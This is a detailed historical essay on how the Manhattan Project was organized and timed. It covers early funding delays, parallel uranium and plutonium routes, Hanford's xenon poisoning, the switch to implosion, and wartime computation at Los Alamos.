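| Starting point | Event | Time to July 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1932 | James Chadwick identifies the neutron | 13 years 5 months |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | 6 years 7 months |
| August 1942 | The Manhattan Project formally begins | 2 years 11 months |
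| March 1943 | The first scientists arrive at Los Alamos | 2 years 4 months |

All four intervals are correct, although the longest is almost six times the shortest. The 28 months from March 1943 measure how long one laboratory needed to design a bomb when others had already worked out the theory and were preparing to make the materials. The interval from 1932 includes almost seven years in which nobody knew that fission existed. The three years and nine months from Roosevelt's decision is the fairest measure of what money and urgency achieved, but it applies only to a field as advanced as nuclear physics was in October 1941. Anyone who cites the bomb as a precedent for another field has to say which of these starting points that field has reached.

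### The delay of 1939 to 1941

The American program could have started earlier. In March 1939, George Pegram of Columbia arranged for Fermi to explain fission to the Navy, which expressed interest but did nothing more. Szilard then drafted a letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. The economist Alexander Sachs presented it on 11 October, and Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards.

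The US government at first spent little on uranium research, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that Henry Smyth wrote in 1945. On 1 November 1939 the government's uranium committee recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide, and by 20 February 1940 the Army and Navy had provided $6,000. In June 1940 a group of physicists asked for about $140,000, and in November Columbia signed a contract for $40,000. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while the Radiation Laboratory had a budget of several million. The bomb eventually cost nearly $2 billion, so the early projects that established its feasibility in the United States accounted for about 0.015 percent of the total.

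Some of the delay had a scientific reason. At its meeting in April 1940, the committee held back its recommendations because Columbia was still measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. If carbon absorbed too many, a graphite reactor would not work. The favorable result was available by mid-May. The recommendations had to wait for this measurement, but it held up the committee for less than three weeks. The reorganization of war research that summer caused a much longer delay, since almost five months passed between the physicists' request and the Columbia contract.

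Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 nuclear physicists generally thought a weapon was too far off to examine closely and expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did. Smyth adds that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly knew what to do, and that a small group of immigrants around Szilard made most of the early approaches.

The best-known delay was in the American response to the British findings. The MAUD Committee sent its minutes and reports to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941, Mark Oliphant, who directed the Birmingham physicists, flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar, and visited Briggs. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Oliphant's later recollection that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe and had not shown them" to his committee. According to the museum, Oliphant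 told the committee to work on nothing but the bomb, which he expected to cost $25 million, about one-eightieth of the eventual bill. He then lobbied Ernest Lawrence, who had built the first cyclotrons at Berkeley, as well as Fermi, Bush and Bush's close colleague James Conant.

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay of August 2026, retells the story to argue that funders of AI safety research should actively recruit senior scientists. The story is true but incomplete, because the safe did not keep the findings from the people who made the decision. Bush received a draft of the MAUD report in July, just after an American review had disappointed him, and Conant also saw British material that summer. Atomic Archive's Smyth Report mentions Oliphant's visit only briefly, as one of several sources of informal discussion. Oliphant probably hastened the decision by winning over Lawrence, who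 pressed the case with Conant in September, but nobody can say by how much.

Vannevar Bush discussed the bomb program directly with President Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, with Vice President Henry Wallace present. Roosevelt agreed to enlarge the program, find special funds and share information fully with Britain. He did not wait for the National Academy of Sciences' third review, which arrived on 6 November. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt two years earlier had led to $6,000 in funding. Bush had a detailed British assessment to present, and he ran an agency that could act on it.

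Adding up the periods when the next step required only a meeting, a payment or a decision gives a rough estimate of the time lost to institutions. The waits were 10 weeks for Einstein's letter, 16 for the first $6,000, 21 for the Columbia contract, and about 12 between the draft MAUD report and Roosevelt's approval. They total about 59 weeks, or thirteen and a half of the 34 months between the discovery of fission and the decision. Research continued during these waits, so removing them would not have brought the bomb forward by that much, but the count also omits any time lost to small budgets between the waits. Much of the remaining time went into work that the decision depended on, such as identifying the right isotope and checking the British calculations against new measurements.

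### Whether the same money would have helped in 1932

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on AI policy, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that the government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. The science was not yet mature enough, they argue, to show where the money should go.

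The research that excited physicists in 1932 supports this argument because it suggests where the money would have gone. That spring, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton at Cambridge had split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If every proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. Lawrence nevertheless called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" in 1933 and planned to keep working on raising the hit rate. A crash program would most likely have backed people like him, and they would have built excellent machines for a method that could not produce useful energy.

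It is harder to argue that money would have bought nothing. Fermi produced fission in 1934, and Gosling notes that some scientists already saw a chemical resemblance between his products and lighter elements. Hahn and Strassmann later identified fission with a separation technique that chemists had used for decades, so more chemists working on uranium might well have found it sooner. If they had found it in June 1934 and everything afterward had taken as long as it really did, the first test would have come in January 1941, or around the end of 1939 without the institutional waits. Even on these generous assumptions, the bomb would have missed 1935 by more than four years.

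More spending on accelerators and on training physicists in the 1930s would have helped anyone who started work on a bomb in 1939. Berkeley's cyclotron produced the first plutonium, and Los Alamos borrowed university accelerators for its measurements. But a sponsor who wanted a weapon in 1932 would have had no reason to single out uranium.

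## Uranium and plutonium plants built before the research was finished

On 5 October 1942, soon after Groves took command of the Manhattan Project, he asked the Met Lab's scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for a bomb. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent. They told him it could be off by a factor of ten either way. In his memoir, Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). He ordered the factories anyway, because they would take so long to build that waiting for a better estimate would have delayed the bomb.

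### Where the money and people went

The project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the uranium plants, took 63 percent, and Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos took 4 percent, and research and development elsewhere took another 4 percent. Together, these last two cost about eight percent as much as the rest of the project, close to the seven percent for radar. The total was almost five times the $400 million estimate that Bush and Conant had given Roosevelt in December 1942.

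The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that the accounts class 73 percent of the spending as "plant", which probably means construction and other one-time costs. This category includes most of the research and development budget, but the share is still about 70 percent without it. Wellerstein thinks that secrecy helped to hide the factories. The government could declassify the physics more easily than the engineering, so Smyth's official history was mostly about physics.

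These shares measure only expense, and a cheap step can delay a program as much as a costly one. Without a working design from Los Alamos, whatever the other 96 percent of the money produced would have been useless as a weapon. Most of the money went into construction because the plants were expensive to build and more workers could speed up the work.

Employment on the Manhattan Project grew from very little in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944, though Los Alamos never had more than a few thousand employees. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about half a million people worked on it at some point during the war. The total is so much larger than the peak because people kept leaving. Construction at Hanford lost about 20 percent of its workers every month. To maintain an average force of 22,000 there, recruiters interviewed 262,040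 applicants and hired 94,307, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor*. Groves could keep building despite this turnover because he could hire construction workers from all over the country, whereas OSRD had run out of unoccupied scientists by 1944.

### Several routes at once

In the spring of 1942, Conant advised Bush to keep five methods of making bomb material going. All five looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might make some take six months or a year longer than others, so dropping some early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves adopted the same rule that October. If one method was good and another promising, he would build both, because "time was more important than money".

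| Route to bomb material | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | Full-scale plant at Oak Ridge; last of three linked stages in 1945 |
| Gaseous diffusion of uranium | Full-scale plant at Oak Ridge, producing from January 1945; second stage |
| Thermal diffusion of uranium | Passed over at first; revived in June 1944 and producing from early 1945; first stage |
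| Centrifuge separation of uranium | Less promising by 1943; abandoned by 1944 |
| Plutonium from graphite reactors | First full-scale reactor started at Hanford in September 1944 |
| Heavy water, a backup in case graphite failed in the reactors | Plants built for $27 million; little wartime use |

By pursuing several routes at once, Groves spent more money to finish sooner. Suppose a program has three possible routes, each of which takes two years and has an even chance of working. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs, on average, 1.75 times the price of a single route and takes three and a half years, but it may take six. Starting all three at once costs three times the price of a single route and gives an answer in two years. Both approaches have the same 87.5 percent chance of success.

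The benefit of adding routes falls quickly. If each of m independent routes works with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each route has an even chance of working, adding a second raises the chance that at least one works from 50 to 75 percent, while a fourth adds only about 6 percentage points. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied parallel development in the 1950s and found that extra routes added little beyond three or four. One of them, Richard Nelson, used the atomic bomb as an example in 1959. He recommended parallel routes when nobody knew enough to choose one and there was no time to try them in turn. He thought it was better to do more background research first when there was plenty of time.

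The formula also assumes that the routes fail independently, but the uranium plants' problems were not independent. Both large plants were behind schedule by the spring of 1944.

By 1941 physicists had identified seven ways to separate uranium and understood the principle of each, so in this respect the science was mature and Groves had a list of routes. Lenfle, a management researcher, describes the project as a case of unforeseeable uncertainty, in which managers cannot list what might go wrong, but this was true of only some of its problems.

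### Building before the pilot results

The other way to save time was to start each phase before the previous one had ended. In November 1942, weeks before the Chicago reactor first ran, the project's leaders decided to skip the pilot phase and go directly from research to full-scale production. DuPont, the chemical company that ran Hanford, designed and built the plant and developed its components while the supporting research was still under way. Groves wrote that the project's leaders always assumed success long before they had any real basis for it.

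DuPont built a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, which began making plutonium in November 1943, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*. By then, work had begun on the B Reactor, Hanford's first full-scale reactor. The Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* dates the start of construction to October 1943, while ASCE dates it to 7 June. The Oak Ridge reactor was also a poor model for the B Reactor, because it used air for cooling and the B Reactor would use water. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Dale Babcock’s and Samuel McNeight’s Interview* that the change to water made this part of Hanford a completely new venture. The designers were planning for more than a million times the power of the Chicago reactor, using research that was mostly about a year old.

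Project managers today usually learn to complete and approve one phase before paying for the next. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper by Lenfle and a co-author, who found that experienced managers reacted with distaste when told the real story of the project.

### How the uranium plants came to work together

By the summer of 1944, the uranium plants had missed every delivery date, and plutonium-240 had ruled out the bomb design that Los Alamos had planned to use for plutonium. Philip Abelson, a physicist working separately for the Navy, had continued developing thermal diffusion, which could enrich uranium only slightly. That June, Oppenheimer proposed using it as a first step and feeding its product to the other uranium plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build copies of Abelson's equipment. The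 new plant cost about $16 million, less than one percent of the project's total.

In February 1945, the committee that planned production worked out the best order for the three plants: thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Results in April confirmed it. The three competing methods had become stages of one process, and Lenfle judges that combining them very probably saved the uranium route.

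He concludes that managers can combine parallel routes as well as choose among them. Nelson and later writers had treated the routes as competitors, from which the manager eventually picks one. Groves and Oppenheimer also joined routes together, added one that others had rejected, and moved staff between routes as results came in. The uranium plants were unusually easy to join because they all made enriched uranium, differing only in the degree of enrichment, so one plant could take another's output without a new design. Two partly working routes to a plutonium bomb could not have been joined this way.

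Lenfle studied a single project that was already known to have succeeded, so the case cannot show how often this strategy fails. He also acknowledges that almost unlimited funds made it easier. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, compared the bomb with Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, and found that Polaris relied on tight control of the design process instead. Wellerstein points out that, even with all these routes, the bomb project only just produced three bombs by the summer of 1945, and that a few more months of delay could have left it with none before the war ended.

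### The Hanford shutdown of September 1944

The B Reactor soon tested the decision to build before the research was finished. A reactor runs at steady power when k, the growth factor of the chain reaction, is exactly 1. Designers include enough uranium to push k slightly above 1, and operators bring it back down with control rods, which absorb neutrons. If anything else absorbs neutrons, k falls, and the operators must withdraw the rods to compensate. Babcock remembered the original design as having a very small margin above 1.

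Fermi loaded the first piece of uranium on 13 September 1944, and the chain reaction began at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September. For about three hours after midnight the reactor ran without trouble, at a higher power than any previous reactor, according to Atomic Archive's *Pile Operation*. Then the power began to fall. The operators gradually pulled the control rods all the way out, but by the evening of the 27th the reaction had stopped.

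The physicist John Marshall came on duty just as this happened. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Marshall's Interview*, he recalled that he and the chief operator looked for a water leak, then for a leak of the helium that filled the reactor, since air in its place would have absorbed more neutrons. They found neither. During the next shift, a colleague had the rods pulled out to take a measurement, and the reactor started again. It stopped again a few hours later. The recovery was their best clue, because a leak was unlikely to have repaired itself.

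Crawford Greenewalt, who directed DuPont's technical work on the project, plotted the changes that night and got a straight line, which he took as a sign of radioactive decay. (In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, he remembers using paper with two logarithmic scales, but decay gives a straight line on paper with only one.) The power had taken hours to fall, so John Wheeler, who had left Princeton to work with DuPont, inferred that fission must be producing a harmless nucleus that took several hours to decay into the absorber. The reactor had recovered after several more hours, so the absorber must itself decay into something harmless. Wheeler checked a chart of known nuclei and found only one pair that fitted, iodine-135 and its decay product xenon-135.

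He recalled in 1996, in Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement*, that he made this diagnosis within a day. Fermi, usually a skeptic, accepted it. Marshall remembered two teams, one around Fermi and one around Wheeler, reaching the same answer from the positions of the control rods. By that afternoon Fermi had formulas that predicted how the reactor would behave.

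Physicists give cross sections in barns, and the one for xenon-135 was about 3.5 million, far larger than any they had measured before. In Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock put the largest value then known at about 50,000 barns. Wheeler had already calculated that the reactor could tolerate a fission product with a cross section of up to about 150,000 barns.

The earlier reactors had not revealed the problem because they ran at much lower power. The faster a reactor splits uranium, the more xenon it makes, and at low power there is too little to notice. According to Leona Marshall, a physicist who worked with Fermi, the Oak Ridge reactor had shown odd behavior that might have been poisoning, but nobody could prove it. So a longer pilot phase might also have missed the xenon, unless the pilot reactor had been nearly as powerful as the production reactor.

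The operators solved the problem by adding more uranium. The physicists had calculated that about 1,500 fuel channels would be enough, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004, so the operators could fill extra channels until the chain reaction continued despite the xenon. George Bankoff, an engineer who worked on the reactor, wrote that the output became steady at about 1,950 channels. By his figures, the operators needed about nine-tenths of the spare channels, so a slightly smaller margin would not have been enough. DuPont removed the first irradiated uranium on 25 December, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford on 2 February 1945.

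### Who foresaw the problem

People who were there disagree about why the reactor had spare channels. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, Wheeler says his job was to imagine everything that could go wrong, including harmful fission products, and that the DuPont engineer George Graves added channels after talking with him. Babcock remembered going with Graves to warn the manufacturing director that the reactor would probably fall short of its planned power. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, who simply followed the chemical engineer's habit of adding a third to the required capacity. Roger Rohrbacher, another Hanford veteran, had heard that Greenewalt persuaded Groves by asking who would be blamed if the plant failed.

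All of these accounts date from decades later, and some are compatible. Worthington could have applied a routine margin while Graves used Wheeler's worries to defend it. Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning* reports that some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious, so the margin needed defending. Graves's colleagues wrote a comic poem about his insistence, in which he roars that "the longhairs may have missed".

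None of the participants claims to have predicted xenon. Wheeler claimed only to have worried about fission products in general, although the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* says he had warned of xenon by name. His allowance of 150,000 barns was less than a twentieth of xenon's actual cross-section. Nobody chose 2,004 channels to match the real danger, and the margin was large enough partly by luck.

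The margin could make up for missing knowledge because the reactor's instruments showed the loss of power within hours and the shutdown did no lasting damage. Physicists also had a chart of fission products and their lifetimes, so they could identify an effect they had never seen before. The extra channels needed to fix the problem were already in place. Babcock and Graves had asked for them when the shield blocks through which the fuel had to pass were about to leave for Hanford. After start-up, radiation would have made many changes to the reactor impossible. Bankoff believed that the reactor would have been unusable without the extra channels, while Babcock claimed only that it could not have reached its planned output.

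Spare capacity did not help with failures that stayed hidden or that more of the same material could not fix. Radiation injuries among plant workers might not appear for years, so nobody could wait for them and then correct the design. A larger reactor would not have solved the plutonium-240 problem, because the isotope was in the product itself.

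## The plutonium problem at Los Alamos and the new science it required

Hanford's operators solved the xenon problem by adding more uranium. The other surprise of 1944 concerned the plutonium itself, and it left Los Alamos without a usable design for a plutonium bomb. When the laboratory opened in the spring of 1943, its main design was the gun, which fires one piece of fissile material at another so that together they sustain a chain reaction. The physicists hoped to use it for both uranium and plutonium. In July 1944 they abandoned the gun for the plutonium bomb and turned to implosion, which had been a secondary project. They tested a working implosion device one day short of a year later.

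That year is the best evidence against Oppenheimer's 1945 claim that wartime scientists had merely exploited what was already known. He later weakened the claim himself, recalling in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb* that implosion was the most difficult set of problems and "not a branch of physics which anyone was very familiar with".

### Why nobody could measure the problem earlier

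Some heavy nuclei occasionally split without first absorbing a neutron, and this spontaneous fission releases neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, the two pieces take long enough to meet that a stray neutron may start the chain reaction too soon and make the bomb fizzle. Bohr and Wheeler had explained spontaneous fission in principle, but the designers needed to know how often it happened in plutonium, which required counting the fissions.

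Emilio Segrè, a physicist who had fled Italy in 1938, led the counting. Hoddeson and Westfall recount in *Introduction* (2010), the opening chapter of *Critical assembly*, that three of his graduate students drove by jeep every day for eight months to a log cabin in a canyon, 14 miles from the main laboratory, to look for spontaneous fissions. Such counting is slow when the sample is tiny. The random error in a count of N events is about √N, so it takes 25 events to know a rate to within 20 percent. At one fission a week, that would take almost six months, and only a larger sample, not more staff, would shorten it.

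Larger samples had to come from a reactor, and reactor plutonium turned out to be a different material. Segrè's first samples came from a cyclotron. In a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 stays among the neutrons long enough to absorb another one. It then becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously at a far higher rate. The Oak Ridge reactor began making plutonium only in November 1943. In the spring of 1944, a plutonium sample in the cabin produced a startling trace on the students' oscilloscope. Measurements on Oak Ridge plutonium confirmed the presence of plutonium-240, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*. (The writer Richard Rhodes, interviewed by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, attributes the discovery to plutonium from Hanford, but the first reactor there did not start until September, after the laboratory had abandoned the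 plutonium gun.)

The finding was only partly a surprise. Glenn Seaborg, whose group had discovered plutonium, had warned that plutonium-240 was likely to form. Bernstein (2007), in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*, notes that physicists expected high rates of spontaneous fission but did not expect reactor plutonium to contain so much of this isotope. Segrè's group was looking for this kind of problem, whereas nobody at Hanford had been looking for xenon. The laboratory could therefore schedule the measurement, but even with more physicists it could not have made the measurement until a reactor had supplied the sample.

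Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240, because it has the same chemistry as plutonium-239. Separating the two isotopes would have required another plant like the ones at Oak Ridge. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun.

The uranium gun still looked sound, but the project expected enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, and enough plutonium for several (Lewis 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*). Without implosion, Hanford's plutonium would be useless for the war. In a new timetable on 7 August, Groves promised General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and implosion bombs between April and June if the experiments went well.

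### A neglected fallback and a new organization

Implosion had come up at Oppenheimer's Berkeley conference in the summer of 1942, but the theorists paid it little attention because the gun design seemed simpler. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer nevertheless began small experiments during the laboratory's first year, using explosives to squeeze metal cylinders. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, gave this work low priority, and Neddermeyer struggled to make the metal collapse evenly.

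John von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician who already advised several military research centers, saw the experiments in the autumn of 1943. He argued that a faster implosion would be more even, would need less fissile material than a gun and would work with less pure plutonium. Oppenheimer was excited by the idea and assigned George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and explosives expert, to perfect the method. Parsons and Neddermeyer did not get along, so Kistiakowsky took over dealing with the scientists. This was before anyone had measured reactor plutonium. By the time the gun failed, the fallback, implosion, had received about nine months of serious attention, mostly because scientists expected it to produce a more efficient bomb.

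Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within weeks. Robert Bacher, a physicist, led the new G Division (for "gadget"), which experimented with implosion and designed the bomb. Kistiakowsky led X Division, which handled explosives. Hans Bethe continued to lead the Theoretical Division, where Rudolf Peierls had just replaced Edward Teller as head of the implosion group because Teller was more interested in the hydrogen bomb. Parsons concentrated on the bomb's overall construction and delivery. In September, Army pilots began practicing with dummy bombs, although research "had not yet charted a clear path to the final product", according to Atomic Archive's *Reorganizing for the Final Push*.

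The staff grew quickly. By Rhodes's count, the Army sent about 1,200 recruits with some technical training, and many of them joined X Division. The founders of Los Alamos expected about 300 research and support staff, but by the end of the war about 7,000 people were living and working there. The planners accepted a remote mesa because they had a small project in mind, according to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official record written just after the war. The site then limited how fast the laboratory could hire. Its pool of human computers, who did calculations with desk machines, never grew beyond 25, and Lewis names the housing shortage as one reason.

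*Exploring the Plutonium Implosion Weapon* (2010), a chapter of *Critical assembly*, counts seven experimental programs on implosion that the new divisions ran in parallel, each with its own way of recording a test explosion, such as X-rays or photography. Theory was still incomplete, so the teams mostly worked by "informed trial and error", using what theory they had to choose the next trial. The chapter describes "few highlights or definitive measurements, many ambiguous steps, and numerous failures". Because several programs measured the same things, agreement among them gave some confidence even when no single result was convincing. Groves had paid for several routes to bomb material in case some failed. The extra implosion programs were useful even when all of them worked. By February 1945 the staff were asking how to build an implosion bomb, no longer whether they could.

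### Shock waves on punched cards

To choose their trials well, the teams needed to calculate how shock waves behave. A shock wave is a sudden jump in pressure that travels through a material faster than sound. Physicists knew the equations but could solve them exactly only in a few special cases. Otherwise they had to divide the material into thin layers, calculate how each layer moved during a short time step, and repeat the calculation from the result. The time step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross one layer, or the errors grow until the results are useless. Halving the thickness of the layers therefore doubles both the number of layers and the number of time steps, quadrupling the work.

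Los Alamos inherited much of this knowledge. Morgan and Archer (2021), in *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods*, trace it to wartime research on bomb blast. Bethe had reported on shock waves to OSRD in May 1942, and von Neumann wrote several reports over the next year and a half. In Britain, William Penney and Geoffrey Taylor studied explosions, and Peierls had tried to calculate blast waves step by step. When Peierls explained his approach at Los Alamos in February 1944, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that he was not satisfied with the laboratory's own methods. Peierls had found the limit on the time interval between steps by trial. His new colleagues at first named the rule after him, apparently unaware that the mathematician Richard Courant had already found it.

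The machines also came from outside. Astronomers had been adapting punched-card accounting machines to scientific calculations since the late 1920s. Los Alamos ordered a set from IBM to solve a problem with the gun, but by the time the machines arrived, on 4 April 1944, implosion had become more pressing, and the first implosion calculation began about a week later. A deck of cards recorded the state of all the layers at one moment. Operators carried the deck from machine to machine through about a dozen operations to produce the state one short interval later. Where the shock wave passed from one material into another, the calculation was too complicated for the machines, so the human computers did it.

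The laboratory started so quickly partly because the staff had tested the procedure by hand in March, while waiting for the machines. Each human computer did a single operation and passed a card to the next person, and together they worked as fast as the staff expected the machines to run. In a race that April, they kept level with the machines for two days, until they tired. Los Alamos was also lucky to have Naomi Livesay as its programmer. She was a mathematician and one of very few people in the world who knew how to use the machines for science. She had come in February for another job, which no longer existed when she arrived.

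Each step of such a calculation needs the result of the previous one, so a second set of machines would not have finished a single problem much sooner. Improved multipliers from IBM, in use from November 1944, did save time by reducing the number of operations in each step. The operators, mostly soldiers, also learned to run two or three problems at once on cards of different colors, so fewer machines stood idle. The physicist Richard Feynman thought the operators worked harder once Oppenheimer let him tell them what the calculations were for.

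It is unclear how much faster the work became. Lewis reports that the time for one problem fell from three months to about three weeks. But Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, dates the end of the first calculation to May 1944, so it took eight weeks at most. Output certainly rose, from eight problems in 1944, by Lewis's count, to twelve between April and July 1945, by Archer's. Most of the improvement came too late to affect the main decision. The slower calculations had already helped rule out the design the laboratory favored until late 1944 and support one that the theorist Robert Christy had proposed that September.

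Los Alamos added a set of numerical methods. Von Neumann published the first in March 1944, and by mid-month the staff had at least four approaches to choose from. Morgan and Archer trace many current methods of simulating shock waves to this work. The experience also changed careers. Richard Hamming, who helped maintain the machines, later invented codes that let computers correct errors in their own data, and the operator John Kemeny co-invented the programming language BASIC. Lewis, Archer and Morgan all work at Los Alamos and have some reason to stress its influence, but Archer also records a failure. In May 1945 IBM opened a laboratory at Columbia University to take on some of the overflow, but the project eventually stopped sending it work because theorists could solve those equations faster by other means.

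### A metal that nobody had handled

Plutonium metal was less familiar than shock waves. Chadwick, introducing the anniversary issue of *Nuclear Technology* in which these articles appeared, names the metal as the one area that did not benefit from earlier British research. At the end of 1943, chemists had only micrograms of it. *The Taming of Plutonium* (Martz, Freibert and Clark, 2021) reports that the first measurements of its density varied widely. Such disagreement would normally suggest impure samples or careless work.

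The conflicting density measurements were largely due to the metal itself. Many solids change their crystal structure with temperature, as tin does when it turns from a white metal into a gray powder in the cold. Plutonium has six such structures, or phases, at ordinary pressure. Each packs the atoms differently and has its own density, so two careful measurements could differ and both be right. By early 1945 the metallurgists had found five of the six phases and measured their densities to within 0.1 gram per cubic centimeter of the values accepted today.

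In about eighteen months, the amount of plutonium the Los Alamos metallurgists handled grew from micrograms to kilograms, a factor of a billion. They had little theory to work from and no time for methodical procedures, so they often relied on intuition and experiment. Abandoning the plutonium gun helped a little, because implosion did not require such pure metal. They already knew that other metals had phases and how to look for them, so they did not need a new kind of science to make sense of plutonium's confusing densities.

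The wartime staff did not fully understand plutonium, but they learned enough to make the parts for one device. Knowledge of the metal kept growing after the war. Researchers later identified its sixth phase, and the *Plutonium Handbook* of 2019 has seven volumes.

### Neutrons in tiny samples

The cross-section measurements on tiny samples stayed closest to prewar physics, and many of the wartime values are now in an international database. It was harder to calculate how neutrons spread through a lump of material when some escape, some are captured and others cause fission.

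Ludwig Boltzmann devised the general form of the exact equation in 1872 to describe gases, and physicists can adapt it to neutrons by adding up everything that creates or removes them at each point. The wartime staff could not solve it in most realistic cases, so they used diffusion theory, which treats neutrons rather like ink spreading through water and becomes unreliable near surfaces and boundaries. Sood, Forster and colleagues (2021), in *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos*, describe how the wartime staff gradually improved this method. By the summer of 1943 the theorists knew they could not assume that every neutron had the same speed, but calculations with several speeds were cumbersome. In July 1944 Feynman's group simplified them by assuming that neutrons keep their speed when they bounce off a nucleus. This is not strictly true, but it let the group treat each speed separately,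 and the results were good enough.

Until early 1945 Los Alamos did not have enough uranium or plutonium to test its theorists' predictions on large pieces. But it had a small research reactor, which started in 1944 and was the first to use enriched uranium, so the theorists could apply their calculations to a real system. Several of their shortcuts lasted. A method that Robert Serber introduced in March 1945, and that the British physicist Alan Wilson had found independently a year earlier, remained the laboratory's main one until the late 1950s.

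### What the laboratory postponed

Some good ideas were not developed until after the war because rougher methods were sufficient. Step-by-step calculations went wrong at the shock front, where pressure changes abruptly. Von Neumann's method produced false oscillations there, and the alternatives required a separate calculation by hand. In a letter to von Neumann on 28 March 1944, Peierls suggested treating the material as far more viscous than it really is. This spreads the shock over a short distance, so the ordinary calculation still works. The theorist Robert Richtmyer developed this idea, now called artificial viscosity, only in 1948, and he and von Neumann published a version in 1950. It is now central to computer simulations of flow.

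A second method, Monte Carlo simulation, was not invented until after the war. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. He tried to calculate the chance of winning, then realized that he could play a hundred games and count the wins. To apply the same approach to neutrons, a computer follows one neutron at a time, uses random numbers to pick the outcome of each collision, and averages the results. This works for complicated shapes that diffusion theory handles badly, but it is slow, because ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many neutrons.

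Such calculations needed an electronic computer. ENIAC, the first general-purpose one, was ready in December 1945, when Los Alamos used it to study the hydrogen bomb. The first Monte Carlo calculations ran on it in April and May 1948. Los Alamos built its bomb without a full theory of either shocks or neutrons, and some of the same people developed better theory within about five years.

### How new the problems were

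Implosion was new to nuclear physicists, but Taylor, Penney and Kistiakowsky already knew a great deal about explosions, which makes Oppenheimer's two statements easier to reconcile. According to Chadwick, Oppenheimer and Bethe wanted knowledge of shock waves more than anything else from the two dozen British scientists who joined the laboratory. The laboratory therefore solved part of the problem by recruiting different experts. There were no experts on plutonium metal to recruit, but Cyril Smith, who led the metallurgists, knew how to investigate a metal.

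Hawkins and colleagues make the best case that the problems were newer than this suggests. They describe a subject that scientists had explored only in outline, with many problems that nobody could foresee until the work was well under way. This fairly describes plutonium's phases, and it shows that nobody could have listed every sub-problem in 1943. But when a new problem appeared, the staff could usually turn it into a question that a measurement would answer, such as whether a piece of metal had collapsed evenly or what its density was at a given temperature.

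They also got their answers quickly. The human computers finished most problems within a few days, and the punched-card machines eventually took a few weeks. Implosion tests could use ordinary metals, so they did not have to wait for plutonium. Rhodes says the scientists ran hundreds of experiments before they were satisfied, in the spring of 1945, that the design would probably work. Fast results matter a great deal in trial and error, because a team that gets each result within a week can make about fifty attempts in a year, instead of the two it could make if each result took six months.

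The timing of the crisis also helped. Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford on 2 February 1945, six and a half months after it abandoned the plutonium gun. Until then the laboratory could not have built a plutonium bomb of any design, so the first half of the work on implosion delayed the project little, if at all. If the plutonium had been available in July 1944, the same research would have delayed the bomb by a year.

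### The Trinity test

The separate experiments and calculations could not show that everything would work together. The laboratory trusted the uranium gun enough to use it in war without a full test, but did not trust implosion that far. Oppenheimer recalled that on the day of the test, 16 July 1945, one could still reasonably believe that some necessary part was not in order. Earlier, the staff had worried that a failure might lose the plutonium. They built a concrete bowl to try out ways of recovering it and ordered a huge steel vessel that could contain the explosives, but used neither for the test.

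The device worked, 16 days after the end of the period Groves had forecast to Marshall for the first implosion bombs. His forecast was far better than the MAUD Committee's in 1941, but he made it with less than a year to go, when the plants were nearly finished and most of the remaining problems were known.

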